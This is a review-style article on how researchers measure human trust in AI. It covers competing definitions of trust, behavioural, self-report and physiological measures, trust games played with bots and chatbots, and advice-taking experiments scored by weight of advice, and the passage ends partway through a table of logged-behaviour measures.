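# Behavioural Experiments as Measures of Trust in AI

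## What trust in AI means and how it is measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's expectation that an AI system will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists study it because people who trust a system beyond its abilities may follow it into a mistake, while people who trust it too little may reject useful help. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, gives examples of both errors from before modern AI. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

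Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly and have to infer it. They often infer it from what participants do in an experiment, such as how much money they send to a program, whether they take its advice, or whether they follow a robot to an exit. How well this works depends on how closely the behaviour is related to trust, so researchers first need to define trust.

### Two definitions

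Two definitions of trust dominate the field. Lee and See called trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. The older definition comes from workplace research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) described trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party is willing because they expect the second to do something that matters to them, and their willingness does not depend on being able to check or control what the second party does.

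Mayer and colleagues' theory of trust assumes that the trusted party acts by choice, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Some philosophers similarly argue that people cannot genuinely trust AI. As Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, the objection is that genuine trust depends on the trusted party having good will or responding to obligations. A program does neither, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat a system as something to trust whether or not they are right to. They cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say that they trusted the AI, but unnatural to say that they trusted the moon. This reply seems good enough for measurement, because an experimenter can study an attitude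 that participants hold even if the machine does not deserve it.

The two definitions place trust at different points on the way to action. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. Mayer and colleagues put trust one step later, at the intention. *Trust Us*, a conference paper on these two definitions, joins them with a simple model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive.

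Mayer and colleagues had already proposed a comparison of this kind, between a person's level of trust (T) and the risk they perceive in the situation (R), leaving aside what they think of the particular party. The person takes the risk if T is greater than R and declines it if R is greater. The rule is crude, but it implies that a researcher who sees a participant take the risk learns only that T was greater than R on that occasion, not by how much. When a mistake would do almost no harm, R is close to zero, so a participant with very little trust will act the same way as one with a great deal.

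Both definitions treat trust as separate from acting on it. A supervisor can be willing to let an employee handle an important account, but takes no risk until handing it over.

### A patient and a treatment

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed the methods of 83 papers and identified three elements in the definitions of trust it found: vulnerability, positive expectation, and trust being an attitude. It explained these elements and related concepts with the example of a patient.

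A doctor proposes a treatment to a patient with a serious illness. The patient is vulnerable because the treatment may fail or have severe side effects. The patient still thinks a bad outcome is unlikely, which is the positive expectation. This view is an attitude because the patient can hold it before starting the treatment.

Suppose instead that the illness is mild, the treatment has no serious side effects, and the patient agrees without considering anything else. Vereschak and colleagues would call this confidence rather than trust, because the patient has little to lose. Mayer and colleagues made the same distinction, citing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. In his example, a person who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and never considers doing otherwise, is confident. Trust involves weighing several options and choosing one while knowing that other people may let you down.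 In many laboratory tasks, as with the mild illness, participants have little to lose.

Distrust is harder to define because researchers use the word differently. Vereschak and colleagues speak of distrust when a patient has no positive expectation of a treatment. They report that researchers have come to regard distrust as a separate attitude from trust, so one person can hold both at once. For example, a patient might expect a drug to work but suspect the doctor's reasons for choosing it. Lee and See used the word for trust that falls short of what the automation can do. One team may therefore describe a participant as having low trust while another describes the same participant as distrustful.

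Reliance is a behaviour. Patients rely on a doctor when they let the doctor's recommendation decide their treatment, whatever their reason. A patient with no other doctor or drug available may take the treatment while expecting little from it. A patient can also trust the doctor completely but go without the treatment because they cannot pay for it.

Perceived trustworthiness is a judgement about the doctor, which the patient might base on the diplomas on the wall or a friend's recommendation. A healthy visitor with nothing at stake could reach the same judgement. Mayer and colleagues divided such judgements into ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well by the person) and integrity (whether they hold to principles the person accepts). In practice, the distinction between trust and perceived trustworthiness is blurred. Everett and colleagues note that questionnaires often ask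 people whether they trust an AI system and, a few lines later, whether it is reliable. They doubt that researchers can or should separate the two concepts entirely.

### One act, several causes

When a participant in an experiment accepts an answer recommended by a program, as a patient might accept a doctor's advice, the researcher has recorded trust-related behaviour. The participant may have accepted the answer because they trust the program or for some other reason.

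Makers of AI coding assistants can log which suggestions developers accept. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticised articles that treat a high acceptance rate as trust, some of which have co-authors at companies that gain from adoption of the tools. Developers may accept a suggestion because they trust it, but Baltes and colleagues note that time pressure and the lack of an alternative can also change behaviour without changing trust. They also describe developers who think little of a suggestion but accept it because they trust the team's automated tests to catch any error.

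Mayer and colleagues described a very similar case among people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague she does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Her cooperation looks like trust, but the manager has removed the risk.

People may also rely on an AI because they lack confidence in themselves, which is probably common in experiments. A participant who knows nothing about the subject does well to copy any adviser that beats guessing. Lee and See listed self-confidence, along with workload, among the factors that affect reliance separately from trust. Checking a recommendation takes time and effort, so if the pay is the same either way, accepting it is the easiest way to finish. Participants who know that a study concerns an AI adviser may also follow its advice because they guess that the researchers want them to. Psychologists call cues that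 prompt such guesses demand characteristics.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) object that simple agreement rates, which count how often a person and a system agree, do not show whether the system influenced the person. The participant may have reached the same answer without the advice.

People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See described operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or for whom the effort of switching it on outweighs the benefit. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk seems high. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint with the reverse pattern, in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their judgements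 about as much after advice from either.

Baltes and colleagues relay an argument from Schmidt and co-authors that behavioural measures may still serve well when a researcher compares groups. Suppose participants are randomly assigned to see advice with or without an explanation. Ignorance of the subject, time pressure and the wish to please should then be about equal in the two groups, so a difference in acceptance must come from the explanation. However, the comparison cannot show how the explanation caused that difference. It may have raised trust, made the advice quicker to check, or taught the participants something about the subject.

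### Behaviour, self-report and bodily signals

Researchers can measure trust in AI in three ways. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as following a recommendation or asking for one. Self-report measures record what people say about their own trust, in a questionnaire or a single rating. Physiological measures record bodily signals, such as skin conductance, brain activity and gaze.

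Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, placed each family of measures in the model of Mayer and colleagues. Self-report can measure a person's general readiness to trust, their view of the system's trustworthiness, and the attitude of trust itself. Physiological measures might capture the attitude during use without depending on the person's self-insight, though Kohn and colleagues saw distinct weaknesses in them as well. Behavioural measures most resemble actual use, but they capture only the last stage of the model, where the person takes the risk, and so are the furthest from the attitude.

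Researchers turned to behaviour because people often do not do what they say they would. *A review of experimental research on organizational trust* (2023), which covers 204 experiments in management research, gives this as a reason for using tasks in which participants have to act. Of those experiments, 125 used such tasks, while the other 79 had participants read about a hypothetical situation and answer questions. Self-report is still cheap and easy to repeat, and it remains the most common choice in research on robots, according to *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025).

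Baltes and colleagues add that, given the definitions of trust, a questionnaire cannot capture a moment in which a person made themselves vulnerable, because filling it in puts nobody at risk. They concede that behavioural proxies do not fully capture such a moment either. Kohn and colleagues stress another weakness of questionnaires, which is that a single rating at the end of an interaction cannot show how trust changed during it.

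Sources differ on how closely reported trust matches behaviour. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people respond to an AI system's written reasoning, assumes that reported trust does not reliably predict behaviour. Alongside a trust rating, it therefore measures whether participants agree with the system and whether they flag errors in its reasoning. The 2023 management review, by contrast, cites several experiments in which attitudes and behaviour tended to match. However, most of that literature concerns trust between people, while the mismatches that Everett and colleagues collected concern AI. It is therefore safer to assume that, for AI, a match between attitudes and behaviour has to be shown in each case.

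In *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, Wong, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a shift over thirty years from self-report toward behavioural and physiological measures, with growing use of several at once. Questionnaires are still common, however. Of the 66 papers with quantitative studies in the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 25 derived measures from logged behaviour, and more than twice as many used questionnaires.

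### Three kinds of validity

A researcher might conclude that people trust medical AI because online volunteers accepted a program's advice on 80 of 100 chest X-rays. That conclusion could be wrong in at least three ways, and methodologists have a name for each.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture. If the volunteers could not read an X-ray and had no better option than to accept, the figure of 80 reflects their lack of training more than their trust.

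External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, systems and settings. For example, radiologists might accept far fewer of an AI program's recommendations than the volunteers in an experiment did, or the same volunteers might behave differently with a program that advises on loans.

Ecological validity is the degree to which an experiment resembles the real situation in ways that affect behaviour. The volunteers had no patient in front of them, no colleague to consult and no blame to fear. Adding a white coat and a photograph of a hospital would make the scene look more medical but would probably not improve ecological validity. The 2023 management review uses an older distinction between mundane realism, which is likeness to the outside world, and experimental realism, which is whether participants take the task seriously. A bare task on a screen can have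 experimental realism without mundane realism.

Data from a real setting can still be a poor measure of trust. A hospital's records of accepted AI recommendations, for example, come from real doctors treating real patients, but the hospital's rules may oblige doctors to accept the recommendations or to justify any refusal in writing.

### How often researchers say what they mean by trust

Readers cannot judge construct validity when a paper does not define the construct. Vereschak and colleagues checked how often this happens. They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery and found 5,026 papers. They kept full papers with human participants, an AI system (including robots and automated vehicles), results on trust in that system, and a task in which the participant made the final decision. The lead researcher read the remaining 254 candidates twice, two weeks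 apart and in a different order, to check that the selection was consistent. The final selection was 83 papers, published between 2005 and the start of 2021.

Only 22 of the 83 papers defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. Lee and See's was the most common, appearing in ten papers. All 11 definitions treated trust as an attitude and eight included positive expectations, but only three mentioned vulnerability, the element that separates trust from confidence.

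Because an act does not always reveal an attitude, the survey recommends the term "trust-related behavioral measures" instead of "behavioral trust measures". Its own terms are inconsistent, however. In the section on definitions, reliance means following a recommendation and compliance means asking for one, but the section on measures swaps the two meanings. Compliance more usually means following a recommendation that the system has given. Anyone comparing two studies has to look at what the participants did, because the label may not make this clear.

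The survey ends before conversational AI came into wide use, and newer reviews give no clear sign that practice has improved since. Baltes and colleagues went through 2,670 software-engineering papers from 2022 to 2024 and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined it, and one referred to an established model. Neighbouring fields did better in a separate sample that the team drew from search results. Of 24 papers on human-computer interaction, 13 referred to an existing model of trust, and of 24 on information systems, 20 built on one. The papers on human-computer interaction date from 1996 onwards and those on information systems from 2000, so the counts show a difference between disciplines more than a change over time.

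Research on robots falls in between. de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, examined 34 articles on human-robot interaction and found that ten did not define trust. About as many used their own definition, six used Lee and See's and two used Mayer's. The share that defined trust is much higher than 22 in 83, but the difference may partly reflect the search, which was for articles on assessing trust and on trustworthiness. Such articles are likelier to define the term than those that only report a result about it. The preprint is also roughly edited (its introduction contains a stray paragraph about a sales-forecasting contest), so the exact counts deserve some caution.

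Some researchers have responded by changing what they measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them from 2023 to 2025, that assessed appropriate reliance, meaning whether people accept a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. To score this, researchers need to know which recommendations were correct, but they don't need a theory of participants' attitudes. However, Raees and Papangelis found no consensus on how to calculate the score, and 20 of the 22 studies also collected subjective measures. The score measures how well people use the advice, but it can't show whether a participant who rejected a bad recommendation distrusted the system or simply knew the answer.

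## The trust game with an AI as partner

In the trust game, participants risk real money on what another player will do, whereas many experiments on AI give them little to lose. The economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the game in 1995 to study trust between strangers. Researchers have since replaced one of the strangers with a chatbot, a robot or a simple program.

### The rules and the break-even point

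One player, the sender, starts with an endowment, E, and decides how much of it, x, to send to the other player, the receiver. The experimenter triples this sum, so the receiver gets 3x. The receiver then decides how much, y, to return, and the game ends. The sender finishes with E − x + y and the receiver with 3x − y. (In the original game the receiver had an endowment of the same size as well, and simply kept it.)

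Suppose a sender with $10 sends $6. The receiver gets $18 and returns $9, so the sender finishes with $13 and the receiver with $9. Both do better than if the sender had sent nothing. But the receiver doesn't have to return anything, and if the receiver keeps the $18, the sender is left with $4. Standard game theory therefore predicts that if both players are selfish, the sender will send nothing, because the sender foresees that the receiver would keep everything.

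Senders in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's experiment sent strangers $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, an average loss of 50 cents, according to *Trusting the Trust Game* (Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve, 2021).

If the sender expects the receiver to return a share r of the tripled sum, then y = 3rx, and the sender expects to finish with E + (3r − 1)x. A selfish, risk-neutral sender, who cares only about their own average winnings, therefore gains by sending only if they expect r to be greater than one third. The receivers in 1995 returned about 30%. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) takes its human baseline from a later meta-analysis of games between people, which put the mean share returned at 37.2%. At that rate, the sender makes a profit of about 12 cents on each dollar sent.

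Under this formula, the expected payoff rises or falls in a straight line with x, so this sender should send everything if r is above one third and nothing if it is below. The amount sent therefore can't distinguish someone who expects 35% back from someone who expects 90% back, because both will send the full $10. A sender who splits the endowment must have another reason, such as limiting a possible loss, following a habit of sharing equally, or hoping that a bigger transfer will earn a better share. Splitting is common. In the British sample that Banerjee and colleagues analysed, the amounts clustered at £5 and £10. It would be a mistake to read £5 as half as much trust as £10.

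### Generosity, risk and betrayal

People may send money because they want the other player to have some. Generosity is cheap in the trust game, since giving up one dollar gives the receiver three. People may also send money because they enjoy a gamble. Some people send less than their expectations alone would justify because they dislike betrayal, and mind losing money more when another person chose to take it than when they were unlucky.

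In 2004 the economist James Cox separated generosity from expected return by adding a dictator game, which kept the tripling but gave the receiver no way to return money. Senders in that game therefore could not be motivated by hope of a return. If one group sends $6 on average in the trust game and a similar group sends $4 in the dictator game, only about $2 of the $6 reflects what senders expect to get back. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) note in *Trust in Humans and Robots* that Cox's work suggested both motives were present.

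In the same year, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser dealt with risk and betrayal by comparing a person with a lottery. They used a simpler trust game with only a few outcomes. The payoffs in Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, show how such a game works. The first player can take a safe 30 points for each player or trust the second player, who then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. A selfish, risk-neutral first player should trust if the chance of a fair partner is above 30/70, or about 43%.

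Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked participants for the lowest chance of a good outcome at which they would give up a safe payoff. For some participants another person decided the outcome, and for others a random draw did. The possible payoffs to each player were the same in both conditions. Appetite for risk should affect answers in both conditions equally. Participants demanded better odds when a person decided, and the difference measures how much they disliked the prospect of betrayal.

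Few researchers run all these controls, so the amount sent usually reflects generosity and fear of betrayal as well as trust. This matters especially when the partner is a machine, because replacing a person with a program may change all three.

### How well the game tracks trust between people

Before using the game on AI, researchers have reason to ask whether it measures trust in the setting Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe designed it for. Banerjee and colleagues used data from 1,052 people who played the game online in July 2018 and answered standard questions about trust. The sample was representative of the United Kingdom by age, gender and income, and participants sent an average of £5.89 out of £10.

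The amount sent had a correlation of 0.12 with answers to the best-known survey question, which asks whether most people can be trusted or whether you need to be very careful. This means that differences in one measure account for less than 2% of the differences in the other. The correlation was 0.125 for a question about whether a stranger would return a lost wallet. For the plainest question, "In general, how much do you trust most people?", it was 0.046, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

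Banerjee and colleagues present the link with the first question as encouraging, and it is encouraging compared with earlier results. They cite a review in which four earlier studies compared behaviour in the game with answers to thirteen survey questions on trust and found no link. Their own link remained after they controlled for generosity, risk-taking and personal background, and it appeared again among 6,025 people in six other countries. But the link is small. After those controls, British participants who sent everything scored about 0.8 of a point higher on a 0-to-10 scale than those who sent nothing.

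The amount sent was much more closely related to behaviour in other games, with correlations of 0.46 with contributions to a shared pot and 0.27 with gifts in a dictator game. Some of that must come from the common format, since people who are generous with the experimenter's money in one game are probably generous with it in the next. Still, the trust game seems to measure a general willingness to cooperate at least as well as it measures the belief that people are trustworthy. The survey question has its own faults, and it is about people in general, while the game involves one stranger and £10, so a low correlation between them does not show which measure is wrong.

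Another difficulty is that people do not play the same way each time. In *Variability in repeated economic games*, 275 people played 16 trust games every two days for three weeks and also filled out a questionnaire on social trust. Their questionnaire answers were stable, but the amounts they sent were not. Behaviour in the first session alone was associated with the questionnaire answers, as was the average over all sessions. This only partly supports the researchers' suspicion that a single session reflects the circumstances of the moment, whereas a questionnaire asks people to sum up how they usually behave.

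Most trust games with machines last a single round. One round is a poor measure of how trusting a particular person is, but it can support a comparison between randomly assigned groups, because variation in individuals' choices largely averages out. Almost all the AI studies use single rounds to compare groups in this way.

### Senders facing machines

Schniter and colleagues ran the version with the most useful controls. Their 387 participants were mostly students, and each sender had $10. One group of 85 senders played with another person. A second group of 71 played with a "robot", which was a program on the laboratory's network. A third group of 73 played with the same program, knowing that whatever it kept would go to a person who made no decisions. The three groups sent an average of $6.01, $6.11 and $6.18, respectively.

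The program chose its returns at random from those that people in the first group had made after receiving the same amount, and the researchers told senders this. The setup was therefore similar to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's lottery, because senders faced the same odds as with a human receiver but nobody could betray them. In the third group, a program also made the decision, but a person stood to benefit, so senders could give out of generosity. Senders should have given more in the third group than in the second if generosity mattered much, and less in the first group than in the third if fear of betrayal did. Neither difference was more than 20 cents.

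That is weaker evidence than it looks. Individual amounts varied by around $3 either side of the average, so with groups of this size a true difference of nearly a dollar could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear what the senders trusted. They knew the program copied people, so a sender who gave it $6 was relying on other students' behaviour and may have had no opinion about robots.

The senders' feelings did differ between the groups. Schniter and colleagues asked about emotions after the game, though not about trust. Senders who had given little felt guiltier than those who had given more when a person stood to benefit, but not when the program played for nobody. Gratitude rose with the amount returned, and anger with the amount lost, most steeply when a person had decided how much to return. Schniter and colleagues suggest that such feelings might lead people to treat humans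 and robots differently over repeated games, which a single round cannot show.

Karpus and colleagues also found that people were at least as willing to trust a machine as a person. They used the game with 30, 70 and 100 points described above, with 397 players in Japan and 403 in the United States. Among Japanese first players, 79% trusted an AI partner and 68% trusted a human. The American figures were 78% and 74%. With about 100 people in each group, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. The AI chose fairly as often as people had in the same position. Participants also read that developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions in a similar way to humans, which encouraged them to compare it with a person. The Japanese data were collected in the summer of 2021 and the American data came from an earlier study, so nobody in either sample had used ChatGPT.

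*The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms*, by contrast, cites several studies in which people cooperated less with an algorithm than with a person and trusted it less. A news report, PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), describes experiments in which players showed less trust when they knew that an AI was making the decisions. When they were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine, they behaved as they would with a person. The instructions given to participants may partly explain why the findings differ. Schniter's and Karpus's teams both told participants that the machine made decisions in a similar way to people, and those who believed this had little reason to treat it differently.

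Some trust games measure reciprocity, the repayment of trust, rather than trust itself. Despite its title, *In bot we trust?* (Upadhyaya and Galizzi, 2023) put its 539 participants in the receiver's position. They learned that a human or a bot had already trusted them, and then decided whether to share the proceeds or keep everything. They shared with 58% of humans and 42% of bots. Karpus and colleagues studied both roles. Americans trusted the AI slightly more often than they trusted people, but only 34% repaid the AI's trust, compared with 75% who repaid a person's. A reader who took repayment as a sign of trust would conclude that Americans distrust AI, though the study found no sign of this.

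### A chatbot, 100 points and three ratings

In the largest of these experiments, people talked to a chatbot before playing the trust game with it. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, recruited 400 people in each of six countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was an AI.

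The researchers varied the chatbot's design and manner. The humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, wrote informally and took varying amounts of time to reply, while the machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered at a steady pace. The chatbot's manner was either warm and curious about the user or mainly factual. Each participant interacted with one of the four combinations.

They then rated their trust on three questions: how much they trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than they trusted other people. They also played a trust game with the chatbot as receiver. Each began with 100 points, worth real money at a rate they knew in advance. The chatbot's reply was not fixed beforehand.

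Participants who met the most humanlike version of the AI rated it 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than those who met the least humanlike version. They also sent it more messages, but they did not send it more points, with a difference between the two groups of only 0.002 standard deviations. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested for the absence of an effect and could rule out one as large as a fifth of a standard deviation. Trust ratings for the whole sample did not change significantly either.

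The game and the ratings agreed overall but differed in some countries. Brazilians who interacted with a more humanlike chatbot reported more trust in it. Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the warm manner. In both countries, the effect on trust that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues single out appeared in the ratings but not in the game points. They call these comparisons exploratory, and with about 100 people per version in each country, only fairly large effects would show up reliably.

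There is reason to doubt that the chatbot's manner could have changed the number of points sent by much. Participants were told that the AI's way of deciding was unknown and that its goal was to maximise its own points. A receiver with that goal returns nothing in a one-round game, so a sender who took the statement literally should have kept all 100 points, however friendly the chatbot had been. Those who sent points must have disbelieved the statement, missed its implication, or had some motive other than profit, and none of these has an obvious connection with emojis and typing speed.

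The ratings also covered whether the chatbot's information is correct, which the game did not test. Accuracy depends on the chatbot's ability, while the amount it returns depends on its aims, so a participant could sensibly trust it on recipes and still send it nothing. The most useful figure for judging the game would be the correlation between the points each participant sent and the ratings they gave, as in the British study of trust between people, but the article does not report one.

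### Why send money to a machine?

Bots have no use for money, which may make them odd partners for a trust game. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, raised this problem about their own experiments and asked 299 people about it. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement that bots want or need money averaged 25.7, compared with 83.1 for humans. Agreement that bots behave as if they wanted money, because someone programmed them that way, averaged 64.6. Most participants apparently thought a bot might well keep their money even if it did not want it.

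Someone who sends $6 to a program can still lose real money, and will send it for profit only if they expect enough back. The sender is therefore vulnerable and has a positive expectation, whether or not the program has feelings. In another experiment, Makovi and colleagues showed that senders form expectations about bots. Before the trust game, senders saw whether the receiver had shared money with a third player. A human who had shared received 54 percentage points more than one who had not. For a bot, the difference was 45 points. The bot's record would hardly have mattered if people sent money to bots out of confusion or habit.

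The sender relies on a human receiver to resist the temptation to keep the money. A program has no such temptation. It chooses y by a rule that someone wrote or that it acquired in training, and the sender has to guess that rule. Sending money on that guess meets Lee and See's definition of trust but fits Mayer and colleagues' theory less well, because betting on an unknown rule is somewhat like the farmer's bet on rain.

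Senders are guessing what rule the AI follows, so they depend heavily on what the experimenter tells them about it. One team said that the program copied earlier players, another that the AI was becoming sensitive to outcomes in a humanlike way, and a third that the AI wanted as many points as possible. It makes little sense to compare the amounts sent in these experiments as if they showed different levels of trust in AI.

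Experimenters also differ in what they say happens to the machine's winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 studies of people playing economic games with machines and found that 132 did not mention it. They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people to test whether it matters. The machine was never the trusted receiver, so the results concern generosity and repayment. Participants shared money at a rate of 30% with another person, 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, and 9% with a machine whose earnings went to nobody. When the instructions did not say what happened to the machine's earnings, the rate was 14%.

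Participants who played without being told who would receive the machine's money seem to have assumed what suited them. Among them, 42% thought that nobody would receive it, compared with 18% of a separate group who only read the instructions and had nothing to gain.

These findings partly reverse the objection. If hardly anyone gives money to a machine out of kindness, the sum a sender entrusts to one is less mixed with generosity than the sum entrusted to a person, so the machine version may be the cleaner measure of what senders expect. But this also makes comparisons between humans and machines harder to interpret. When senders entrust equal sums to both, they may expect more back from the machine and give the person the rest out of kindness, unless fear of betrayal cancels out that kindness. Researchers can avoid some of this problem by telling participants where the money goes, as Schniter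 and colleagues did.

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024) came closest to applying Cox's comparison to machines. Its 730 participants played a dictator game and a trust game with bots whose pictures ranged from machinelike to humanlike. In the trust game, they sent on average more than half their money to every bot except one with an eerie, not quite human face. They gave much less in the dictator game, where the average gift exceeded 20% only for the more humanlike faces. The correlation between the two amounts was 0.26 at most, about the same as the 0.27 among people in the British data. The difference between the amounts is not a valid estimate of trust, because Cox's method requires tripling the money in both games and the researchers tripled it only in the trust game.

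In a follow-up with 150 people, the researchers kept the picture the same and changed the description. A bot described as able to feel pain received larger gifts in the dictator game, but no more money in the trust game. A bot described as able to plan and exercise self-control received more in the trust game. This is some of the best evidence that sending money to a machine in the trust game is different from giving it away. It is weaker evidence about what makes people trust real robots, because participants can easily guess what the researchers expect when they read that a bot has self-control just before deciding whether to send it money.

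### The game as a model of delegation

Yan and colleagues argue that the trust game suits language models well because it resembles the way people use them. Someone who asks a model for a literature review risks citing papers that do not exist, and someone who asks for investment advice risks losing money on an overconfident tip. In both cases the user accepts a possible loss because of what they believe about the model's behaviour, which is how economists define trust. The user is the sender, and the model determines how much comes back. Yan and colleagues attribute the game's limited use with AI to the assumption that AI has no intentions and so cannot meaningfully repay trust, which they consider increasingly outdated given the social abilities of current models.

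The comparison captures the risk well but is weaker on the reason for the loss. A receiver who keeps the money gains at the sender's expense, whereas a model that invents a reference has made a mistake and gains nothing. Yan and colleagues themselves write that trust in AI is mainly about ability and reliability, not honesty or goodwill, yet the receiver in a trust game only needs to be able to return money. A user who is sure that a chatbot means no harm may still check every reference it supplies.

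They also did not test the argument on people. They showed 20 language models a handful of past exchanges, asked each to predict what share a receiver would return, generated new exchanges from the answer and repeated the process until the predictions settled. This yields a model's default expectation about how much receivers return. GPT-4.1's expectation was closest to the human pattern, while some models, including GPT-5.2, predicted lower returns. Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to send a model anything. The comparison with delegation would need evidence that people who send a model more money in the game also give it more of their work, or check that work less.

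The trust game fits better when the machine acts for someone else. Karpus and colleagues say they have this case in mind, and give the example of a cyclist who meets another person's automated vehicle in busy traffic. A shopper haggling with a seller's AI agent is in a similar position. The two sides have different interests, the machine's gain goes to its owner, and the person has to judge whether the machine will take advantage of them. By contrast, people who ask their own assistant for help usually keep their money and have to decide how far to follow its recommendation.

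## Advice-taking experiments

Researchers usually study advice-taking by asking people for an estimate, showing them advice, and letting them estimate again. Psychologists developed this procedure, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice from other people and later used it for advice from algorithms and AI. A participant might guess the weight of a man in a photograph, read that an algorithm puts it at 163 pounds, and then enter a final guess. In some experiments, the researchers supply the advice themselves instead of using an AI.

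### Weight of advice

The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is how far the participant moves as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 150, they have moved 10 of the 23 pounds towards the advice. The weight given to the advice is therefore 10/23, or about 0.43. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, and someone who adopts it fully scores 1.

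In advice-taking experiments, the average weight participants give to advice is typically about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024). Participants would usually make more accurate estimates if they gave the advice more weight. If a participant gives the advice a weight of w, the error in the final estimate is (1 − w) times their own error plus w times the adviser's. When the two errors are independent and neither person is biased, the average squared error is (1 − w)²P + w²A, where P is the participant's average squared error and A is the adviser's. This is smallest when w = P/(P + A), so the best weight is 0.5 when the adviser is as accurate as the participant.

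The formula also shows why the weight is an awkward measure of trust. The best weight depends on how good both the participant and the adviser are, and participants have to guess both. A weight of 0.3 may come from a low opinion of the adviser or a high opinion of oneself. Love and colleagues accept that the measure captures only "relative trust".

The formula also gives no score when the participant's first guess equals the advice, in this case 163 pounds, because it divides by zero. Yet this participant may well trust the adviser more after seeing it agree. If the first guess is 162, small changes produce extreme scores. A final guess of 165, which goes past the advice, scores 3, and a final guess of 161, which moves away from it, scores −1.

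Researchers commonly truncate out-of-range values, counting those below 0 as 0 and those above 1 as 1. In the experiment by Love and colleagues, 26% of responses fell outside the range. Participants answered by moving a slider, and many of these values probably came from slight slips of the mouse when the advice was close to the first estimate. Truncation produced peaks at 0 and 1 that were not in the raw data, as if people had often ignored the advice or adopted it outright. In an older study where people typed in numbers, only 4.6% of responses were out of range, so the peaks in that study were mostly real.

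The average weight a participant gives to advice can also be misleading. Someone who ignores the advice seven times out of ten and adopts it fully the other three times has an average weight of 0.3, without ever having moved 30% of the way towards the advice.

### Other measures of following advice

Many decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, can't be adjusted along a scale. Vereschak and colleagues counted the decision procedures used in the quantitative studies they surveyed. In 46 studies, participants saw a recommendation and accepted or rejected it. In 14, participants decided first, then saw the recommendation and could change their minds. Six studies gave a recommendation only to participants who asked for one, and three gave one automatically and let participants ask for more.

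Researchers can calculate weight of advice only if participants make a first judgement before they see the advice. Vereschak and colleagues point out that this order is rare in real use. In the seven papers that tested working prototypes, the system showed its recommendation immediately. Results from one order may not hold for the other, because people who answer first may defend their answer, while people who see the advice first may never form an independent view.

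The survey also counted the measures that researchers derived from participants' logged behaviour. Of the 25 papers with such measures, some used several.

| Measure | What the researcher records | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Recommendations the participant follows, right or wrong | 18 |
| Requesting advice | Times the participant asks for a recommendation | 4 |
| Accepting wrong advice | Incorrect recommendations the participant follows | 3 |
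| Switching | Times the participant first disagrees, then adopts the recommendation | 3 |
| Decision time | How fast the participant accepts a recommendation | 2 |
| Rejecting correct advice | Correct recommendations the participant turns down | 1 |

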